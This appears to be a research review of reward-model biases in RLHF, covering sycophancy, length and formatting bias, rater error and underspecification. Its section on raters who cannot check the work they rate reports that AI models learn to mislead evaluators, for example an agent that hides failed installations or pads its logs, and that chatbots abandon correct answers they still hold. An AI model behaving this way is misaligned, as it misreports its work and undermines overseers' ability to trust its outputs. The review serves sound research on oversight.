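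Using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express through what they leave out or emphasise. A policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, because otherwise the penalty would also apply to answers that confirm true ones. Checking beliefs is feasible for trivia, but much of GPT-4o's bad behaviour was poor personal advice, which may contain no false statement to detect. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling, and leave open how much usefulness the minimal version would preserve.

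They also suggest replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges, which would avoid copying the raters' bias directly. But AI judges can still introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 values they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. Versions trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it.

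Even a perfect correction would only hold sycophancy at its starting level, which may already be high. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

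These results count against the idea that raters are the main source of sycophancy in every model, but we can infer less from them about reward models. The developers of all three models trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Many of the example answers also came from larger chatbots that had gone through preference training, so raters' biases could have entered through those answers. Each GPT-4o update involved new training of both kinds, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effects.

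### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Later models still give in to users, especially in long conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who kept making new arguments for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the chatbot asserted the user's false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

| Model | False claim: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
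|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The rates for false claims include a few cases, between 2% and 8%, in which the chatbot never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have affected its own result. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so ignorance does not explain most of them.

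No single score captures how sycophantic a model is. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on short moral dilemmas. In some tests the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others merely questioned the answer. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points after a stated opinion and 22 after a mild challenge. A developer who tested only one kind of pushback could easily pick the wrong model.

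Memory seems to make the problem worse, as OpenAI had suspected. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

Some evidence also suggests that users do not want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. In their experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Some got advice from an ordinary chatbot, and some from one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for what people were inclined to do than against it. People rated the more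 sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, although OpenAI's trial users had seemed to like the GPT-4o update.

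## Length, formatting and what happens when a known bias is removed

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers, and length is probably the best-documented bias in reward models. The evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters' preference for length is slight. In one experiment the paper cites, a language model instructed to favour the longer answer matched 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena.

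Training can amplify this tilt, as it does a slight preference for agreement. If a reward model learned only this tilt and β were 0.1, a policy that initially gave the longer of two answers half the time would end up giving it 95% of the time. If the score keeps rising with length, training also favours answers longer than any the raters saw.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of length bias. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, raters chose longer answers disproportionately often, reward scores rose with length regardless of quality, and RLHF produced longer outputs, which could inflate benchmark results.

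Formatting can mislead a reward model in the same way. The benchmark RM-Bench includes hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more appealing length or Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Its top-ranked reward model chose correctly on 89.0% of the easy pairs, 74.7% of the normal pairs and 46.6% of the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. A separate audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, a leading public reward model, found that it gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with an invented quotation from a named official.

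### When a longer answer is better

Adding a missing oven temperature makes a recipe longer, but the recipe improves because of the added information. Repeating the introduction also makes it longer, without improving it. Comparisons record only which answer won, so a reward model can often fit them equally well by scoring either information or length.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once we know the prompt and the answer's other listed features. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which answers we look at and which other features are listed. If the list lacks a good measure of how much information an answer contains, length may be a useful clue to quality, and suppressing it everywhere makes some judgments worse. In one study they cite, two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy on human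 preferences, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

Length can also help predict ratings. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four explicit features: length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, performance on Anthropic's data rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84. But a feature that predicts raters' choices does not necessarily make an answer better.

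### Estimating what a reward model rewards

Developers can use regression to estimate how strongly a reward model responds to wanted and unwanted features. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the data was meant to teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted

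score = baseline for the prompt + sum of imprint(f) × present(f) + error

where present(f) is 1 if the answer has feature f and 0 if it does not. The imprint is the number of points that go with a feature when the other labelled features stay the same.

Researchers compared a small open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had moved the model in the intended direction, but eloquence still raised the score.

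The trained version disagreed with the raters on 26% of all pairs, down from 43% before training. On 8% of pairs, it agreed with them before training but not after. The ratings in this data are noisy, so we shouldn't read the 26% as an error rate. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of the pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with them.

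An imprint is a correlation, so the bonus for eloquence could come from an unlabelled feature that often accompanies it. Rewriting the answers is a more direct test of cause. Revel and colleagues had another language model change the tone of 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only positive tone had a clear effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

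### Removing a direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in five public reward models, four recent ones and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. All five had biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty, the position of an answer in a list and agreement with the user. Their scores also depended weakly on how closely an answer's style resembled that of particular language models.

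The researchers measured length bias with school mathematics problems, because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded, so it was responding to length and not to the mathematics. The recent models had the opposite bias, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers.

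The proposed remedy works inside the reward model and needs no retraining. A reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and typically computes the score as a weighted sum of them, w·h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over the padded solutions, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then replaced h with

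h′ = h − (p·h) p

which changes the score from w·h to w·h − (p·h)(w·p). An answer's score therefore changes most if the answer lies far along the verbosity direction and the weights are sensitive to that direction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred: before → after | Padded correct solution preferred: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
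| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction nearly closed the gap for DeBERTa, but only because the model could not tell right solutions from wrong ones. Three of the recent models became clearly more accurate on padded solutions, while the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was within the noise. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

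Removing a direction also worked well for the bias against hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer had lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing the hedging direction reduced this penalty to below 2 points for every model. The results for position bias were mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation in DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

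The method can do harm when a direction also carries useful information. One test checked whether reward models preferred a high-confidence label on answers they had judged correctly and a low-confidence label on the others. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between label preference and correct judgment from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. The method failed to reduce sycophancy. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's acceptance of users' wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its acceptance of their helpful ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

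### How correcting one bias can worsen another

These tests scored existing answers. Training a policy on the corrected reward can cause new problems, because the features of its answers tend to change together. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a correction aimed at one unwanted feature shifts another without improving true quality.

They illustrate it with a simplified model in which the features follow bell curves and the score is a weighted sum of them. Training weights each answer by exp(score/β), which moves the average of every feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. If the reward model gives a points for each standard deviation of length, removing the length term changes average confidence by

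−ρ × a / β

standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers. Language models can hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, so ρ may well be negative. With ρ at −0.3, a at 0.2 and β at 0.1, confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. The reward for confidence has not changed. The policy becomes more confident because the reward for length had been favouring hedged answers.

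The same formula applies to quality. If length has a correlation of 0.2 with quality, the correction lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The outcome therefore depends on what length goes with in the starting policy's answers:

| Length and quality | Length unrelated to confidence | Length related to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse | Quality rises | Quality rises, but confidence shifts |
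| Unrelated | No change in either | Confidence shifts |
| Longer answers are better | Quality falls | Quality falls and confidence shifts |

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer, and ran each version four times. They asked the trained models trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer.

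| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the strongest penalty, the model became slightly more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

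It is less clear that the experiment shows harm from removing a bias. The 4-point penalty brought length back to roughly where it had started, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or near the noise. The serious damage came with the 8-point penalty, which made answers much shorter than they had been originally. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the weaker result at 4 points to having only four runs. They did not test whether the reward model's scores came to depend more on confidence, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

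They also re-tested two published length corrections by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers. The first, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it. This cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The pooled figure was therefore misleading, because best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy of the chosen mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

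The second was Fein and Lamparth's own direction-removal method. It reduced the same-prompt correlation to about 0.04 and improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. The fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, chose worse answers after the correction, which won only 46.2% of comparisons with the answers it chose before.

### Checking a correction

A fixed set of test answers cannot in general show what effect a correction will have. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by keeping the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same while changing only the starting policy. The test scores stay the same, but the starting policy determines whether quality rises or falls after training and whether another unwanted feature shifts. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help. However, if the test answers come from the starting policy itself, a developer who knows β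 can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, though the estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

The more dependable check is to use the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then examine the answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve found that the policy improved but did not report whether other unwanted features changed.

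Even a clean result covers only the features the developer measured. When other researchers trained three language models with a similar length penalty, answer quality still declined late in training. They traced the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals, which are not on the recommended list of three features.

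## Raters who cannot check the work they rate

A developer can check for a suspected length bias by counting words, but both the developer and the rater may miss a subtle error. The reward model learns from what raters approved, so it does not learn to penalize errors they overlook.

Suppose raters compare a sound summary with a flawed but more engaging one. Everyone who notices the flaw chooses the sound summary, while 80% of those who miss it choose the flawed one. If only 27% notice the flaw, the sound summary wins 42% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores the flawed one 0.34 higher. Collecting more ratings of this kind would only confirm the wrong ranking.

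### Errors that raters miss

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI experiment in which people wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then listed every problem they could find, and they found the planted flaw 27% of the time. They had no time limit and were told to work long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time, but also to read only as much of the source text as they needed.

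In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write Python programs. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. On the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

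The reading experiment used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on human judgements of similar answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This reward matched a rater's verdicts almost as closely as a second rater's did.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Rater error, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
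|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate after training. The last column compares the two versions only on questions that both got wrong. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

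Raters used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort does not explain the result. When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, so we cannot infer from their rates how often people miss the errors of current chatbots. But checking was still difficult in a later Google DeepMind study. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. People working alone with web access were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. The study did not test whether RLHF had made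 the errors harder to spot.

### Ratings based on part of what happened

Some raters could not find the error however long they looked, because they see only part of what the model did. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up, for example, has usually not seen the web pages behind the answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. The rater sees only the log. Here is a simplified version with invented values:

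| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Installation works | Success | 6 |
| Installation fails, error shown | Error | −2 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Nothing | −4 |
| Agent does not try | Nothing | 0 |

The agent can skip the task, or it can attempt the task, fail and hide the failure. Both leave an empty log, so the rater must give them the same rating. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, they rate the log at 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 0, or −0.4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the agent's rating from −2 to −0.4, although it lowers the true value from −2 to −4.

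Now suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that shows its errors averages 2 in both rating and true value. An agent that suppresses them gets an average rating of 2.8 but has a true value of only 1, so ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors. Showing errors gets the higher rating only if the rater thinks the chance of concealment is above 50%.

Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally leaves an empty log, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. The researchers prove that if each outcome always produces the same record, and ordinary RLHF favours a different policy from the true reward, then the RLHF policy must make raters overestimate it more than the truly better policy, give up true value to avoid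 being underestimated, or both.

A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would get the average right without seeing every outcome. But the policy changes during training, and nobody knows exactly how it behaves.

### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knows what raters believe can sometimes work backwards from their ratings. In the installation example, once the zero point is fixed, the rating of an empty log gives

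0.1 × v(hidden failure) + 0.9 × v(no attempt) = −0.4

where v is the true value. The correct values, −4 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and −1, which would make hiding a failure a good idea. More ratings of the same logs cannot settle which pair is right.

Suppose that some empty logs come with a disk-space reading that raises the rater's suspicion to 60%. The rater values these logs at −2.4, which gives a second equation:

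0.6 × v(hidden failure) + 0.4 × v(no attempt) = −2.4

Only −4 and 0 satisfy both. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, ratings determine the true values, apart from an added constant, if every other set of values the task allows would change how the rater compares some of the records. When this condition holds, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values.

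Researchers tested the method on simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. It found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although the researchers attributed one success to luck. Real raters do not form beliefs about every detail of a computer system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling only how strongly raters believe that certain features are present. This proposal is still theoretical.

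### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. This is a problem for developers who hope to learn raters' beliefs and values together from the same ratings. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", including the person's biases, that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

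The Bradley–Terry model shows the problem if we add a factor k for how a rater's choices follow from the rater's values:

P(A over B) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B)))

Let k be how strongly a rater favors the better answer. If the rater chooses A over B 73% of the time, k could be 1 and A could be worth 1 point more than B. But k could also be −1 and B worth 1 point more, which would mean the rater tends to pick the worse answer. Ordinary reward learning assumes that k is positive, and no number of comparisons could prove that assumption wrong.

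Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot infer what people want from their behaviour by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well. One very simple explanation is that people want to do exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Another is that they want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Either takes little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must contain in some form. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. It is also about as simple as an explanation in which people want the opposite and act against their own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, so their argument assumes a reasonable language.

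A developer needs to know what raters would choose without their mistakes, and rival accounts of raters' choices differ on this. Similar reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, so the argument may seem to prove too much. But choosing the wrong account of the universe may do little harm if both accounts make the same predictions.

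Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need assumptions about people that they cannot infer from behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. For reward models, it may be enough to assume that raters usually try to pick the better answer and succeed more often when they have more time and information. Developers could then estimate how often raters err by testing them on questions with known answers.

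The assumptions also don't have to be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. But they also construct small biases that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, so the guarantee holds only when such biases are absent.

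A bias can help a developer infer what a person values, if the developer understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of their goals, so an observer learns nothing about those goals. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can learn what they value.

### Fatigue and distress

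Raters' mistakes may also change as they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress and repeated exposure to disturbing material could make raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose an audit but report no data from preference raters, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

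Training could amplify even a small shift in ratings, as it amplifies a slight preference for agreement or length. In the paper's illustrative example, strained raters produce 20% of the ratings and choose a validating answer 15 percentage points more often than usual, which raises its overall share from 50% to 53%. With β at 0.1, a policy that started evenly split would then give that answer 77% of the time. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift. The most direct test is to check whether the preference for validating answers grows with exposure, which requires records that only the companies hold.

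There is some evidence of drift in other kinds of labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. They gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, a possible sign of inattention, and their agreement with each other fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an image labeller who was almost perfect for about 120 trials and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose this person because of the pattern, so the case does not show how common it is.

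### Expert raters and longer rating times

Experts can catch errors that other raters would miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten specialists who reviewed a model's answers about scholarly papers found incorrect ones. Five worried about false statements plausible enough to mislead a non-expert.

Developers need to test raters' expertise rather than rely on how raters describe themselves. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" was singular or plural in a given text. Crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students of English.

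Experts may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated chatbot responses. On one factor, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, meaning differences between the responses accounted for less than 9% of the variation in ratings. The experts disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. The study attributes much of this disagreement to their different frameworks, so hiring people with more expertise might not reduce it.

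Giving raters more time also has a mixed record. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions, so careful checking is possible, but it is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which collects ratings of legal work, asks raters to stop after 20 minutes even if a precise answer would take longer, and tells them that they seldom need to read a document longer than 100 pages in full.

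Raters in the OpenAI experiment had no time limit and still missed most of the planted flaws. The task-specific reward model that Wen and colleagues used was also trained on untimed judgements, yet raters approved many more wrong answers after the policy was trained with it. Those judgements covered arguments written by people or by GPT-4, so the reward model may have generalised badly to the policy's own arguments.

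### Help from AI

In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people found 45% of planted flaws when shown eight AI-written critiques, up from 27% without them. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed, so they were not simply accepting bad suggestions. In the invented example of two summaries, the same improvement would raise the sound summary's vote share from 42% to 56% and reverse the ranking.

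The benefit was less clear when people compared answers. Human-written critiques made their choices significantly more accurate, but the gains from AI-written ones were too small to distinguish from noise. The models also seemed to detect flaws that they did not explain in their critiques, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

AI help can also introduce errors. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and gave the 280 least certain sentences to people. On these sentences, the majority verdict of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7%, for the AI alone, to 89.3%. Giving raters search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

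On uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, evidence alone raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised it to 86%. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were significantly less accurate than unaided raters, but those who saw only the evidence were not.

Other studies find that people follow AI advice when it is wrong, but the overall effect varies. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court documents, the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses from incorrect advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. On subjective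 tasks, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels moved towards the AI's suggestions.

Prompting people to think critically may help, depending on the prompt. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who considered the assumptions behind an AI-written plan judged it most accurately on average. Those who got only "what if" questions did worse than those who got no prompt.

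Help that improves raters' accuracy may later stop doing so. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after they had gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

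## Reward models that agree on the test data and disagree elsewhere

Even if raters made no mistakes, many reward models could fit their choices and do equally well on test comparisons from the same source, yet disagree about new kinds of answers. Researchers call this underspecification.

Suppose every answer in a data set is either correct with a citation or wrong without one, and raters choose the correct kind 88% of the time. A simple reward model gives *a* points for correctness and *b* points for a citation. The Bradley–Terry fit makes *a* + *b* equal 2 but doesn't determine either number. Their individual values matter once the policy writes correct answers without citations and wrong answers with them. The last column below assumes that the policy initially writes these two kinds equally often and that β is 0.5.

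| Points for correctness | Points for a citation | Ranking accuracy on similar test pairs | Correct, uncited answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 2% |

A few comparisons between correct answers without citations and wrong answers with citations would distinguish these reward models, while even a million more ratings of the kind already collected would not. But the developer has to know to ask for those comparisons.

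The outcome depends on where training starts. With ordinary gradient descent, every comparison in this example changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed throughout training. If *b* starts 1 point above *a*, the fitted values are 0.5 for correctness and 1.5 for a citation. Real reward models are much more complicated, but they also have a starting point, because developers build them from language models already trained on vast amounts of text.

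### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when data are unlimited. They consider an agent that moves between states and earns a reward at each step, and ask which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. The ambiguity is harmless if none of those changes alters the best policy.

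One such change is potential shaping, which replaces the reward for each step with

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except the one for the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, the total reward of every episode shifts by the same amount, and comparisons between episodes don't change either.

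| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach; potential shaping with Φ equal at every start | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero | Not always |

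Noisy raters reveal more about how much they value each outcome than perfect raters do. Suppose perfect raters always prefer outcome A to B and B to C. They would make the same choices whether the values were 10, 6 and 0 or 10, 2 and 0. But an agent choosing between B and a coin toss between A and C should take B in the first case and the coin toss in the second. Noisy raters' choices would show which case applies, because they choose C over B more often when the two are close in value. This works only if their errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which real errors are unlikely to do.

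Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes a policy trained with a KL penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β.

These results are reassuring only if the agent stays in the environment that supplied the data. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the agent reaches very different states, the reward it has learned for them depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Even after smaller changes, demonstrations of good behaviour don't fully determine the reward. If an action starts to have different consequences, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can assign that action any average value. The same problem arises when training moves a chatbot towards answers unlike the rated ones.

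### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google measured how much such reward models can disagree. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The seed set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, the researchers then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models of each size.

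The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models differed more when the researchers used them to select answers. For each Reddit post, one reward model picked the best of up to 64 summaries, and the others then scored that summary.

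| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model picked the top-scoring summary out of 64, about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when reward models with different pretraining scored it. Some loss is inevitable, because the top-scoring summary tends to be one that the first model happens to overrate. But only about a ninth disappeared when the other models had the same pretraining as the first, so they must have overrated some of the same summaries.

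Two reward models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining. Many of the summaries may have been about equally good, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a problem. Larger reward models did not agree more often. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

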